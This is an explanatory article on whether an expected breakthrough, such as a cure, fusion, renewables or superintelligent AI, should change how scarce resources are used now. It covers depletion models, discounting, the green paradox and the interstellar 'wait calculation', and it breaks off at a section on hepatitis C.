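# Should the expected arrival of a transformative technology change how resources are used now?

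## What does knowing an arrival date change?

A transformative technology is one that greatly changes what is scarce, or how long and how well people live. Insulin did this for diabetics in 1922. Controlled nuclear fusion would do it for coal owners, and very capable AI might do it for almost everyone. People who expect such a technology still have to decide how to use their money, medicines, fuel and working hours until it arrives. Economists have studied that decision for about fifty years, at first for oil and other resources that run out. In *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox*, Van der Ploeg (2018) traces the idea of a breakthrough at an unknown date back to a 1974 paper by Dasgupta and Heal. Health economists have since studied a similar decision for patients who may live to see a better drug, and philosophers and forecasters now debate a version about AI.

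### One clinic, three dates

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with a fatal disease and 1,200 doses of a drug for it. One dose keeps one patient alive and well for a month, and a patient who stops taking the drug dies. The clinic cannot get more doses because the manufacturer has closed down. At the normal rate of use, the stock lasts a year. Then the clinic learns that a cure is coming.

If the cure comes in two months, the clinic needs 200 doses to treat all its patients until then. The other 1,000 will be worthless afterwards, so it makes sense to find 500 more patients elsewhere and treat them too. If the cure comes in two years, the clinic has half the doses it needs and must decide who goes without. If the cure comes in fifty years, the stock would last that long for only two patients, who would probably die of something else first, so the clinic may as well ignore the news when deciding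 how to treat its patients.

The drug works equally well in all three cases, but the opportunity cost of using it, meaning the value of the best alternative use, differs. If the cure is two months away, giving a dose to a stranger takes nothing from the existing patients, but if it is two years away, giving a dose to a fifty-first patient this month leaves someone without enough of the drug in the last month.

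Health economists count benefits like these in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that they count as equal to it. In the two-year case, treating all 100 patients until the drug runs out yields 100 QALYs and no survivors. Treating 50 of them for the whole two years also yields 100 QALYs, and 50 people live to take the cure. Now suppose that half a dose keeps a patient alive at 70% of full health. Then all 100 patients can take half doses for two years, which yields 140 QALYs and 100 survivors. This is diminishing marginal utility at work: the more a person already has, the less good one more unit does them, and here the second half of each dose adds less than the first. (A drug that did nothing at half strength would send the clinic back to choosing 50.)

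Length of life may follow the same pattern. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that most people would probably value ten extra years more if added to a 30-year life than to a 1,390-year life. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

Discounting means giving later benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate r, a benefit worth B in year t counts today as B/(1 + r)^t. The usual reason, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, is that people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later. A supplement to the manual, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), builds up a rate of 3.5% from three parts:

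- Pure time preference (δ), which counts a benefit for less only because it comes later, contributes 0.5 points.
- An allowance for disasters and other risks that appraisals normally leave out contributes 1 point.
- The remaining 2 points come from diminishing marginal utility, because the Treasury assumed that consumption per head would grow by 2% a year and that a later pound would therefore go to somebody richer.

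On these figures, £100 in two years counts as £93 today, and £100 in fifty years counts as about £20, using a slightly lower discount rate after year 30. The rate for health is 1.5%, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a rich person than to a poor one. At that rate, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about half as much as one today.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a 3% discount rate for ordinary projects, including health projects, with the money value of health rising over time to make up the difference. The University of York (2026) reported that the government cut the headline rate to 3% in autumn 2026. Under Freeman and Groom's full proposed schedule, £100 in fifty years would be valued today at about £25.

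Discounting hardly matters for the clinic, though. Between two months and two years, the weight on a life saved falls by less than 3%, but the best plan changes completely because the wait is longer relative to the size of the stock. Planners who already model the chance that a patient dies while waiting, as Bostrom does, would count it twice if they also included it in r.

### A date or a spread of dates

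Real clinics rarely learn a date. At best they have a probability distribution over possible dates. The simplest kind has only one number to estimate, a constant arrival rate (λ), which is the chance per year that the technology arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt).

A cure with an average wait of two years has λ = 0.5. Because λ is a continuous rate, the chance that this cure arrives within the next year is 39% rather than 50%, though for small values such as 0.05, λ and the one-year chance are nearly equal. The cure has an 8% chance of arriving within two months, a 63% chance of arriving within two years, and a 14% chance of taking more than four years. A clinic that plans for the cure to arrive in exactly two years, and uses its last dose then, therefore has a 37% chance of running out of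 the drug before the cure arrives.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) proved a general version of this in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*. The best plan for the owner of a limited stock is to have it run out at a known time if the arrival date is known, but to keep some in reserve until the technology arrives if the date is random. No single date can therefore replace the probability distribution of arrival dates, and planning around the average date can lead to large errors. The proof assumes that the last few units of the resource are extremely valuable, which is reasonable for a drug that keeps people alive but less so for most metals.

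A constant λ also implies that the expected remaining wait never shrinks, so after three years without an arrival it is still two years. Real forecasts change over time. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes estimates that have shifted earlier and drawn closer together, although experts still disagree on substantive grounds and may continue to do so until events settle the matter. It recommends favouring investments that are useful across many possible arrival dates.

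The relevant arrival date is when the people concerned can use the technology. A cure that exists only in a laboratory does not help the clinic's patients, and Bostrom notes that many medical advances need long trials and then more time to reach large numbers of people. Even when a technology is usable, people may not use it immediately. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, a new energy source goes unused until owners of the old, cheaper fuel have sold it all.

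### Five links between a present resource and a future technology

The cure makes the clinic's drug obsolete, but the drug also keeps people alive long enough to be cured. Other resources are connected to a coming technology in other ways, and most cases involve one or more of these five connections.

- The technology may replace the resource, so that whatever remains of the stock loses most of its value on arrival. In the usual account of sixteenth-century England, a shortage of timber drove people to coal; Dasgupta and Stiglitz suggest that owners may have run down their woods because better ways of mining coal had arrived or were in sight.
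- The technology may improve on what people can buy now, which gives them a reason to put off buying. Bostrom's example is a patient who postpones a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, while the disease carries on.
- The resource may keep people alive until the technology arrives. Elizabeth Hughes developed diabetes in 1919, aged 11, and lived on a near-starvation diet until she received insulin as a trial patient; she died at 73, according to Mazur (2011), in *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?*
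- The technology may make everyone richer, so that a pound kept for afterwards does less good than a pound spent now. Put growth of 10% a year into the Treasury's 3.5% formula in place of 2%, and £100 in twenty years counts as £11 instead of £50.
- The resource may influence how the technology turns out. In Bostrom's model, safety research gradually lowers the chance that the launch of a superintelligent AI ends in catastrophe.

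A technology that does the job of a scarce resource is a substitute, and economists call it a backstop when its supply is unlimited. The benefit in Hughes's case is the option value of survival, the extra value a treatment has because it lets some people live to receive a later, better one. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* calls this "real option value" and counts it only so far as patients do go on to gain from the later advance. Many of those on the diet did not. Mazur traced 41 early patients of Hughes's doctor, Frederick Allen, and found that 46% were dead or nearly dead by the end of 1917. Mazur also found little sign that the near-starvation diet worked better than the low-carbohydrate diets already in use, and it is hard to say how much it contributed to Hughes's survival.

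### Distant, near and imminent

How near an arrival is depends on how long the present resource or person would last, so ten years can be a short time for a large oil field and a very long time for a dying patient. An arrival is imminent if it comes well before the resource would run out or the person would die, near if it comes at about the same time, and distant if it comes long after. The clinic's stock lasts twelve months, so a cure in two months is imminent and a cure in fifty years is distant. A cure in two years is near, because halving the rate of use would make the stock last that long.

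Dasgupta and Stiglitz define exactly when a substitute for a resource such as oil is "imminent". Each known arrival date has a threshold stock, and later dates have larger thresholds. An owner with more than the threshold should use the stock exactly as if the substitute were already available, and a small shift in the date makes no difference. *Exhaustible Resource Models* similarly finds that, under plausible conditions, today's investment and pricing decisions are insensitive to distant uncertainties, so even perfect knowledge of the future would be worth little. The clinic fits both findings. Its own 100 patients need the same treatment whether the cure is one month away or two, and whether it is fifty years away or sixty. But whether the cure is one year away or two determines who lives, so better forecasts are worth most in that middle range.

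In *Does Real Option Value Influence Oncologists' Treatment Recommendations?*, Li, Elsisi and colleagues asked 201 American cancer doctors about a hypothetical patient with metastatic cancer and a median survival of six months. A new drug that would add six months of life was due in six months, by which time half of such patients would have died. Even so, 68% of the doctors said the prospect of the drug would influence the treatment they recommended now, and 76% were likely to discuss it with the patient. Each extra month of waiting multiplied the odds of such a discussion by 0.91, so an extra year would reduce the odds to about a third of what they were. The doctors may act differently with real patients.

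Whether an arrival date is near or distant depends partly on how long people expect to live. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. If death rates fell in proportion, waiting fifty years for AI would carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years does today: five years at the present rate and forty-five at a tenth of it. An arrival fifty years away, which is distant for most adults now, would then be near. Preparations also take time, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many may not mature soon enough if human-level AI comes between 2026 and 2029, as some heads of AI companies forecast.

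### Why no single rule follows

Whether a closer arrival date favors saving resources or using them can depend on how close it is. The clinic should start holding doses back when the date moves from fifty years away to two years, but give them away when it moves from two years to two months.

The prospect of a breakthrough in renewable energy gives oil owners a reason to pump faster while they still can, an effect known as the Green Paradox because it raises emissions in the short run. But it also makes them explore less, so more oil stays in the ground, and Van der Ploeg shows that this can offset or even reverse the first effect. Netanyahu, Just and Olson (2005), in *Depletion of natural resources, technological uncertainty, and the adoption of technological substitutes*, find that when a society expects a better substitute, it can make sense to delay adopting the usable one it already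 has, possibly forever.

Even the discount rate does not always affect timing in the same direction. In Bostrom's model, an AI launch would greatly lengthen lives if it succeeds and kill everyone if it fails. A higher discount rate favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the distant extra centuries. But if a successful launch would also make life much better, a large enough gap in quality reverses the effect, and a higher rate favours launching sooner.

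### What serves an aim, and who may go without

So far the question has been prudential, namely which use of the resource best serves a given aim. If half doses fail and the clinic wants to cure as many patients as possible, it should pick 50 and treat them for two years. The arithmetic doesn't settle the ethical questions of whether the clinic may turn the other 50 away and how it should choose whom to treat.

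British practice partly separates efficiency from fairness. Under the Green Book, officials should seek the most social value from a limited budget and separately assess which groups gain and lose. For projects that span generations, Freeman and Groom want the undiscounted benefits over time to be published, so that people can debate fairness without adjusting the discount rate.

The prudential question can have different answers for different people. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner, even at some risk, because they may not live to see a safer launch, while the young and healthy have more time to wait. Any one date therefore favours some people over others. Bostrom's analysis also uses a person-affecting view, meaning that it covers only people who already exist. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he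 described this view as one possible part of a larger ethical position and declined to endorse it as the whole.

Members of the public face the same difficulty. The citizens' jury in *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* considered whether to fund drugs for very rare diseases. The jurors considered that patients might survive long enough for a later discovery, but judged this too weak a reason to pay for a treatment. One asked about paying for more suffering "on the off chance that something could be discovered in 10, 15 years". Others were uneasy about making that choice for the patients at all.

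## How fast should a limited stock be used up when a substitute is coming?

If a substitute is coming, holding back too much of a scarce resource wastes it, while using it too quickly leaves people with neither before the substitute arrives. Dasgupta and Heal (1974) studied the case in which an invention makes the remaining stock worthless. Dasgupta and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to substitutes that cost something to produce.

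Their model assumes that everyone knows the size of the stock and that extracting it costs nothing. The substitute (their example is controlled nuclear fusion) will do the job equally well, at a constant cost per unit that everyone also knows in advance. Only the arrival date may be uncertain, and nobody can bring it forward by spending more on research.

### When everyone knows the date

An owner of the resource can sell a unit today and earn interest at rate r, or keep it and sell it later. If owners expected the price to rise more slowly than r, they would all sell now, which would push today's price down until waiting paid just as well. If they expected it to rise faster than r, they would all wait, and today's price would go up. So as long as owners are selling some of the stock and keeping the rest, the price must grow at rate r. Economists call this the Hotelling rule, which Harold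 Hotelling published in 1931.

In the model, competing owners who follow this rule also give users the largest total benefit, after discounting, that the stock can provide. The rule therefore describes both what a market would do and what a planner should do, provided that a pound is worth the same to everyone and that using the resource harms nobody else. (Oil fails the second condition, because burning it warms the climate.)

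Suppose the stock is 100 units and r is 5%. Buyers spend a total of £500 a year whatever the price, so demand is unit-elastic and doubling the price halves the amount they use. Suppose also that the substitute will be free, so any units left when it arrives are worthless.

The price rises by 5% a year, so use falls by 5% a year, and only the starting rate remains to be chosen. The best plan uses the last unit at the moment of arrival. If use starts at x units a year and shrinks at rate r, the total used over T years is x(1 − e^(−rT))/r. Setting that equal to the stock S gives

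x = rS/(1 − e^(−rT)).

The starting rate is 52.5 units a year if the substitute arrives in two years, 12.7 if it arrives in ten, and 5.4 if it arrives in fifty. If it never comes, users should start at 5 units a year and go on using 5% of whatever remains. Spreading the stock evenly over fifty years would mean using 2 units a year, but discounting shifts use earlier, so the fifty-year plan starts above that rate and ends at less than half a unit a year.

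A substitute that is far off barely changes how fast the stock should be used at first. Learning that it will arrive in fifty years, rather than not at all, raises the starting rate of use by only 9%. Moving the arrival from two years away to one nearly doubles that rate.

In this example, a nearer date always means faster use, whereas the clinic had to slow down when its cure moved from fifty years away to two. This is because even a tiny amount of this resource is worth having, so it makes sense to spread the stock over fifty years. At the clinic, doing that would have meant giving each patient a fiftieth of a dose, and they would all have died.

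Most substitutes aren't free. Suppose this one costs £100 a unit to make. The resource would also sell for £100 today if nobody expected a substitute (£500 of spending divided by 5 units). With a substitute this expensive, owners can keep selling the resource after it arrives, as long as they charge less than £100.

If the substitute were already available, the resource would start at £50 a unit and people would use 10 units a year. The price would then rise by 5% a year and reach £100 after 13.9 years, just as the stock ran out. Nobody would buy the substitute before then, so the plan is the same whether it arrives in two years or in ten. It would go unused for about twelve years in the first case and four in the second.

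If the substitute is instead fifty years away, owners have to make the stock last until then, exactly as they would for a free substitute. The price climbs from £92 to about £1,100, then falls to £100 on the day the substitute arrives.

This is Proposition 1 in Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Which of the two patterns occurs depends on whether the stock is above or below the threshold for the substitute's arrival date. With these numbers, the threshold is 10.5 units if the substitute arrives in two years, 65 units if it arrives in ten, and about 1,100 units if it arrives in fifty. A stock of 100 units is above the first two thresholds and far below the third.

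If faster research costs more, the model implies that society should not pay to have the substitute ready before the old stock is about to run out. That makes sense for a harmless resource, but it would be poor advice for coal or oil because the model leaves out the damage from pollution.

The model also bears on the history of English timber and coal. People in it always finish the old resource before they start using the new one, even when news of the invention made them run the old stock down. So we can't tell which caused which from the fact that coal came into wide use after the woods had gone. Dasgupta and Stiglitz suggest looking at the price of timber, which on their account should have risen to roughly the cost of an equivalent amount of coal before the woods ran out.

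### When the date is uncertain

Now suppose the substitute may arrive at any time, at a constant arrival rate λ. Consider an owner who keeps a unit worth p for a short time θ. There is a chance λθ that the substitute arrives, in which case the price changes at once to a fall-back level, p̂. Otherwise the price rises by a small amount dp. Owners who care only about the average outcome will be willing both to hold and to sell if holding pays as well, on average, as money in the bank:

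λθ·p̂ + (1 − λθ)(p + dp) = (1 + rθ)p.

As θ shrinks towards zero, this gives the growth rate of the price for as long as the substitute has not arrived:

growth rate of p = r + λ(1 − p̂/p).

The second term compensates owners for the risk of a sudden loss. If the arrival would leave the price unchanged, p̂ equals p, so the term disappears and the Hotelling rule applies again. If the arrival would make the remaining stock worthless, p̂ is zero and the price grows at r + λ. For any substitute that costs something to make, the growth rate lies in between.

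When planners don't know when a change will come, they sometimes add its yearly chance to their discount rate. The formula shows that this is correct only if the stock left over at that point will be worth little or nothing. Dasgupta and Stiglitz point to a parallel in Menahem Yaari's work on saving. A person who doesn't know when they will die and doesn't care what happens to their money afterwards should add their yearly risk of death to their discount rate. Someone who wants to leave money to their children should add less, or nothing.

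In the 100-unit example, the substitute is free, so any stock left when it arrives is worthless, and adding λ to r is correct. With unit-elastic demand, the starting rate of use is (r + λ)S. An average wait of ten years means λ = 0.1, so with r = 0.05 the starting rate is 15 units a year.

| Wait for a free substitute | Starting rate if the date is known (units a year) | Starting rate if only the average wait is known |
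|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 52.5 | 55 |
| 10 years | 12.7 | 15 |
| 50 years | 5.4 | 7 |
| It never comes | 5 | 5 |

If the substitute costs £100 a unit, the correction is much smaller. With an average wait of ten years, the price starts at £57 and would fall to £50 if the substitute arrived immediately. The risk of that £7 loss adds only 1.25 points to the price's growth rate, raising it from 5% to 6.25% at first, and use starts at 8.75 units a year. A planner who added the full 10 points would use 15 units a year, about 70% too fast.

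Suppose the substitute arrives after exactly ten years, when 37 units remain and the price has reached £120. The price drops to £73 that day and then follows the Hotelling rule. People start buying the substitute six years later, when the old stock runs out.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz allow for only one invention. If people expect an even better substitute to follow the first, owners still face the risk of a sudden loss after the first is discovered. Just, Netanyahu and Olson find that the faster price growth continues in that case.

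### Why planning on one date fails

When Dasgupta and Stiglitz wrote, economists who calculated how fast to use up a resource usually assumed that the new technology would arrive in a particular year. Dasgupta and Stiglitz cite a 1973 energy study by William Nordhaus as an example. No single date gives the right plan, and the 100-unit example shows how badly a plan based on the wrong date can turn out.

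If the free substitute takes ten years to arrive on average, a planner who treats ten years as certain starts by using 12.7 units a year and runs out at year ten, when there is still a 37% chance that the substitute hasn't arrived. A planner who allows for uncertainty starts faster, at 15 units a year, but also slows down faster. At year ten, this planner has about 22 units left and is using 3.3 a year, and the stock never runs out completely.

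Choosing a different date doesn't help, because any plan built on one date uses up the whole stock by that date, and the right plan always keeps some in reserve. Assuming the substitute will arrive in 8.1 years gives the right starting rate of 15 units a year, but the stock would run out after 8.1 years, with a 44% chance that the substitute had not come. Assuming fifty years cuts the chance of running out first to less than 1%, but if the substitute arrives in year ten, 57 units go to waste.

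A planner can, however, allow for the uncertainty through the discount rate. If they plan as if the substitute will never come, but discount at r + λ(1 − p̂/p) instead of r, their plan will be right until the substitute arrives. But this rate changes as the stock shrinks. With the £100 substitute, it starts at 6.25%, reaches 8.9% after ten years without an arrival, and keeps rising towards 15%. The planner has to solve the whole problem to find the rate, so this method saves no work, although they know that the rate lies between r and r + λ. All of this also assumes that λ is known, when in practice people may have little idea what it is.

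### When uncertainty favours saving

In the table, the stock is used faster at the start when the substitute's arrival date is uncertain than when it is known and equal to the average. With the £100 substitute, uncertainty slows early use. The starting rate is 10 units a year if the substitute is known to arrive in ten years, but 8.75 if the date is uncertain and averages ten years.

Proposition 3 in Dasgupta and Stiglitz shows that uncertainty about the arrival date always favours saving if the stock is above the threshold for the average date. If the stock is very small, uncertainty favours faster use, as long as buyers cut back enough when already very high prices rise further.

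When the stock is large, a substitute that arrives earlier than expected changes nothing, because people would have gone on using the old resource anyway. But they will run short if it arrives much later than expected, so it makes sense to keep more in reserve.

People with very little of a resource need not be the most careful with it, which was an unexpected result. The proposed explanation is that cutting back also does more harm when there is little to go round. The example with a free substitute shows another reason. In that example, the starting price under uncertainty is exactly the average of the starting prices for all the possible dates. The starting price is about £10 for a known wait of two years, £39 for ten and £92 for fifty, and it can never go above £100, so early dates pull the average down by more than late dates push it up. The average is £33, compared with £39 for a known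 wait of ten years, and the lower price leads to faster use.

How elastic must demand be? For very small stocks, the starting rate under uncertainty divided by the rate for a known average date is

(r + λ)(1 − e^(−rη/λ))/r,

where η is the elasticity of demand at very high prices, or the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. Uncertainty favours faster use if this ratio is above 1. With r at 5%, that requires an elasticity of at least 0.95 for an average wait of two years, 0.81 for ten years and 0.50 for fifty.

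Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, use an elasticity of 0.59 for oil. If that figure also held at very high prices, uncertainty about when a substitute will arrive would be a reason to save a small oil stock if the average wait were ten years, but to use it faster if the average wait were fifty. A drug that patients need in fixed doses has an elasticity close to zero, so uncertainty is a reason to save it.

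Proposition 4 covers stocks of every size, for demand whose elasticity stays constant or falls as the price rises. If demand is elastic enough at very high prices, uncertainty leads to faster use of stocks below a single critical size and more saving of stocks above it. With the £100 substitute and an average wait of ten years, that size is about 19 units. If demand is not elastic enough at very high prices, uncertainty favours either saving for stocks of every size, or saving for small and large stocks and faster use for those in between.

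Dasgupta and Stiglitz urge caution about both propositions. With a constant arrival rate, making the date more uncertain also changes the average wait, so they could not study uncertainty by itself. They also doubted whether the average was the right date to compare with, and the example suggests they were right to. When the average wait is ten years, the substitute has an even chance of arriving within 6.9 years, the median wait. If it were known to arrive then, the starting rate would be 17.1 units a year. The starting rate under uncertainty is 15, which is slower than that but faster than the 12.7 for a known arrival in ten years.

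These differences are also fairly small. Not knowing the date changes the starting rate by less than a third in every row of the table, while moving a known date from fifty years away to two makes the rate almost ten times as high. A planner benefits more from knowing roughly how far away the substitute is, and from keeping a reserve, than from working out whether uncertainty raises or lowers the first year's use.

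### The green paradox

When a resource does harm, using it faster because a substitute is coming has a cost that its owners don't bear. With oil this is the green paradox, which the economist Hans-Werner Sinn named in 2008: owners who expect clean energy sell sooner, and emissions rise in the short run. (It is a response by sellers, and so differs from cutting emissions less now because one expects to remove carbon from the air later.)

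Van der Ploeg models a single owner of oil reserves who expects a breakthrough in renewable energy. The breakthrough has an arrival rate of 0.1 a year, so the average wait is ten years, and it cuts the cost of renewables from 100 to 20. Renewables can't do everything that oil does, so oil keeps some of its value afterwards. With interest at 4%, the owner extracts 15.5% of the remaining oil each year while waiting for the breakthrough, compared with 8% if it had already happened or were never going to happen. If the breakthrough were certain to come in exactly ten years, the starting rate would be about 12.5%, so in this case uncertainty about the date speeds up extraction. If the date were uncertain and the breakthrough would make oil worthless, the owner would extract 28% a year while waiting.

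The offsetting fall in exploration comes from the same loss of value. On these figures, the prospect of the breakthrough makes a given stock of oil worth about 28% less to its owner. Subsidies for clean energy research strengthen both effects because they make an early breakthrough more likely. Which effect matters more for the climate depends mainly on how strongly exploration responds to the price of oil. Rising extraction costs can also offset the green paradox, because a cheap substitute may make the last, most expensive oil not worth pumping.

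Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, tried to measure the balance with a model of the world oil industry matched to prices, drilling and output in 2023. In the main scenario, demand for oil falls to zero over 75 years. Kellogg ran it once with producers who foresaw the whole decline and once with producers who always believed that demand would fall no further. The difference between the runs is the effect of expecting the decline, separate from the effect of the decline itself.

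Most oil comes from wells that cost a lot to drill and then produce for many years, so a producer who expects demand to fall drills fewer of them. In Kellogg's model, producers cut their initial investment by 2.0% before demand has changed. Expecting the fall in demand reduces the total amount of oil extracted by 4.8%, in addition to the reduction caused by the fall itself.

The green paradox reappeared when Kellogg changed the assumptions. If investments paid off immediately, expecting the decline raised total extraction by 2.3%. If, in addition, every producer discounted future profits at only 3% a year, it raised extraction by 11.0%. In the main scenario, only Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used a rate that low, and the green paradox was important for them. All other producers used 9%. At that rate, profits many decades away count for almost nothing, so these producers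 had little reason to save oil for later, and little reason to extract it sooner when its future value fell.

The effect is also small overall in a later model, presented in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026). The carbon price in this model rises gradually, and oil owners know its whole future path. They bring forward a little extraction at most, but spending on exploration drops sharply and stays low, so new discoveries eventually no longer replace what they extract.

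These results come from models and are hard to test, because researchers rarely know what oil owners expect. Norman and Schlenker tested them using the Waxman–Markey bill, an American plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions that politicians debated in 2009 and 2010 but that never became law. People could bet on whether the bill would pass, so the betting odds gave a daily measure of expectations. When the odds rose, prices of oil for future delivery fell, and they fell more for later delivery dates. Traders also kept less oil in storage. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use at the time by 2%.

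Two findings suggest that the bill made oil cheaper, rather than cheap oil making the bill more popular. The link between the bill's odds and oil prices was stronger on days when the odds moved a lot, and those moves mostly followed committee meetings that politicians had scheduled well in advance. Oil prices on one day also had no significant link with changes in the odds the next day.

However, a fall in oil prices doesn't prove that people burned more oil. Kellogg notes that prices would also fall if people expected limits on oil and stopped investing in equipment that burns it, because demand would fall. This is the reverse of the green paradox.

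The evidence is also more about laws than about substitutes. Norman and Schlenker compared oil prices with several decades of American newspaper coverage and found that prices fell when there was more news about international climate negotiations. News about renewable energy policy had no significant effect. They suggest that support for renewables may lower prices by bringing a cheaper substitute closer, but may also raise them because governments have often adopted it in place of limits on fossil fuels. They also cite a study by Grafton, Kompas, Long and To, which found that oil production rose along with the production of biofuels, a direct substitute. But governments may find it easier to subsidise biofuels when demand for all fuel is high, so high demand could explain both increases.

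Evidence on investment is also mixed. Kellogg cites two studies of how oil producers reacted to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, one finding that it raised their investment and the other that it lowered it.

One of Kellogg's three patient producers, the United Arab Emirates, has since said openly that it wants to sell its oil while it can. On 1 May 2026 it left OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits its members' output. *UAE left OPEC to pump more as end of oil era looms* (El Dahan, Choukeir and colleagues, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser Anwar Gargash, who said that the world was close to the "autumn of the hydrocarbon age" and that a country able to produce oil should do so and invest the income elsewhere. The Hotelling rule is based on the same choice between leaving oil in the ground and selling it to invest the money. But Gargash said the main reason for leaving was OPEC's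 quotas, which had held the country's output to about 3.5 million barrels a day when it could produce 4.85 million. The country also plans to raise its capacity to 5 million by 2027, whereas Kellogg's model predicts that investment will fall in the industry as a whole.

Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026) quotes analysts at the research firm Rystad Energy, who expected producers with spare capacity to prioritize selling their reserves over collective restraint as demand nears its peak. Politics also played a part in the UAE's exit. The article describes the country's long frustration with quotas in a group that Saudi Arabia dominates, and quotes analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected the exit to bring the UAE closer to American policy.

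Output has risen since then. According to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), the country pumped 3.9 million barrels of crude a day in September, 15% more than in February, although its state oil company disputes the data. The war with Iran, which began at the end of February, makes the cause hard to identify. One analyst thought leaving OPEC had clearly helped. Another mainly credited the country's willingness to take risks and restart exports earlier than its neighbours.

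## When is it better to wait for the new technology than to use what exists?

An oil owner can sell a little every year, so news of a coming substitute changes how fast they sell. Other decisions can't be spread out over time. A patient has one operation, and a family replaces its heating system perhaps once in twenty years. If they use today's technology, they will usually miss the better one, at least for a long while, so they have to decide how long to wait.

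Waiting another period for the new technology is better only as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the loss from delay. That loss is whatever people go without in the meantime, plus any harm that gets worse. This comparison matters only for choices that are hard or expensive to reverse or repeat, because people who could freely switch later would lose nothing by using the old technology now. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* makes this point about organ transplants. Nobody can undo a transplant, so a doctor who is unsure may do better to observe the patient longer and learn more before listing them.

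When a technology improves steadily, people can decide whether to wait by comparing the losses and gains one period at a time. But if a drug will arrive in three years and change nothing until then, a patient has to compare the loss from the whole wait with the whole gain, because the first year of waiting brings only a loss.

### The wait calculation

In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years flying to another star and find that people who left later in faster ships have already settled there. The "wait calculation" in Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) gives the time to leave so that nobody who departs later can arrive first.

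Suppose a trip takes 100 years with today's ships, and the travel time halves every 20 years.

| Leave in year | Length of trip (years) | Arrive in year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 36 | 29 | 65 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 103 |

At the start, waiting a year shortens the trip by 3.4 years, so waiting is worth it. The saving shrinks as the trip gets shorter. By year 36, waiting another year shortens the trip by only about a year, and anyone who leaves after that arrives later.

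Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the general formula. If the trip takes τ years today and the travel time halves every h years, someone who waits t years arrives after

t + τ·2^(−t/h)

years. This total is smallest when t = (h/ln 2)·ln(τ ln 2/h), and at that point the trip takes h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44h. With h = 20 that is 28.9 years, however long the trip would take today. The traveller therefore doesn't need to work out a departure date in advance. They can check each year how long the trip would take, and go once it takes less than 28.9 years.

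Faster progress can make the best wait longer or shorter. In the example, the traveller should wait 32 years if travel times halve every 40 years, and 36 years if they halve every 20. If they halve every ten years, the best wait falls to 28 years, because the trip soon becomes so short that waiting longer would save little time. If halving takes longer than 69 years, progress is too slow to justify waiting, and the traveller should leave at once.

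Kennedy's own example was a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. He assumed that achievable speeds double every century, as quoted by the space blog Centauri Dreams. The best plan would then be to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, according to figures in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). But Heller compared an 1804 steam locomotive with the Voyager 1 spacecraft and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. Using 15 years instead of a century cuts the wait to about 140 years.

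Heller warns that growth rates like these are very hard to predict. However, the exact departure date matters much less than the growth rate. In the 100-year example, anyone who leaves between year 25 and year 48 arrives by year 67, at most about two years after the earliest possible arrival.

Kennedy thought travellers should not wait for a sudden breakthrough, because he considered a single discovery that transforms travel unlikely, and because people who wait for one may find that growth has slowed and that they should have left earlier. Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal discussed in Heller's paper, may be a counterexample. It would use lasers to push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light, which would put speeds about 150 years ahead of the historical trend if it worked. Someone with good reason to expect a jump of that size should wait for it, even if ordinary progress would not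 justify waiting.

### If everyone waits

The calculation of how long to wait assumes that ships keep getting faster while the traveller stays at home. That is reasonable for one traveller among many, but less reasonable for a whole civilisation, because engineers learn to build faster ships partly by building the slower ones that come first.

A reader of Centauri Dreams gave the example of a calculation they had run in 1982, which took a $100,000 computer a year. Decades later, a $400 home computer could do it in under two hours. Waiting would have saved a lot of money, but only because other people kept buying computers. If everyone had waited, the sales that paid for better machines would have collapsed.

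The halving time h therefore depends partly on how many people act. If nobody launches anything and progress stops, the traveller who planned to leave in year 36 still faces a 100-year trip and arrives in year 136. Yet each traveller would prefer someone else to go first. A government or other large buyer, whose choices affect the pace of progress, should count what people learn from early use as a benefit of acting now, which makes the best wait shorter.

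Whether to wait also depends on the aim. In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, Millis (2011) points out that the prospect of a faster ship is a reason to wait only if the aim is to arrive first. If the aim is to improve the technology, he argues, it is better to launch soon and often.

A patient who turns down an old drug probably does little to slow the next one, which depends more on laboratories and clinical trials. Patients can therefore apply the waiting rule without worrying much about what happens if others do the same. Before 2014, many patients with hepatitis C waited for new drugs.

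### Hepatitis C and the "warehouse"

Hepatitis C is a virus that scars the liver, usually over many years. Doctors grade the scarring from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis), which can lead to liver failure or cancer. They count a patient as cured if the virus is still undetectable some months after treatment.

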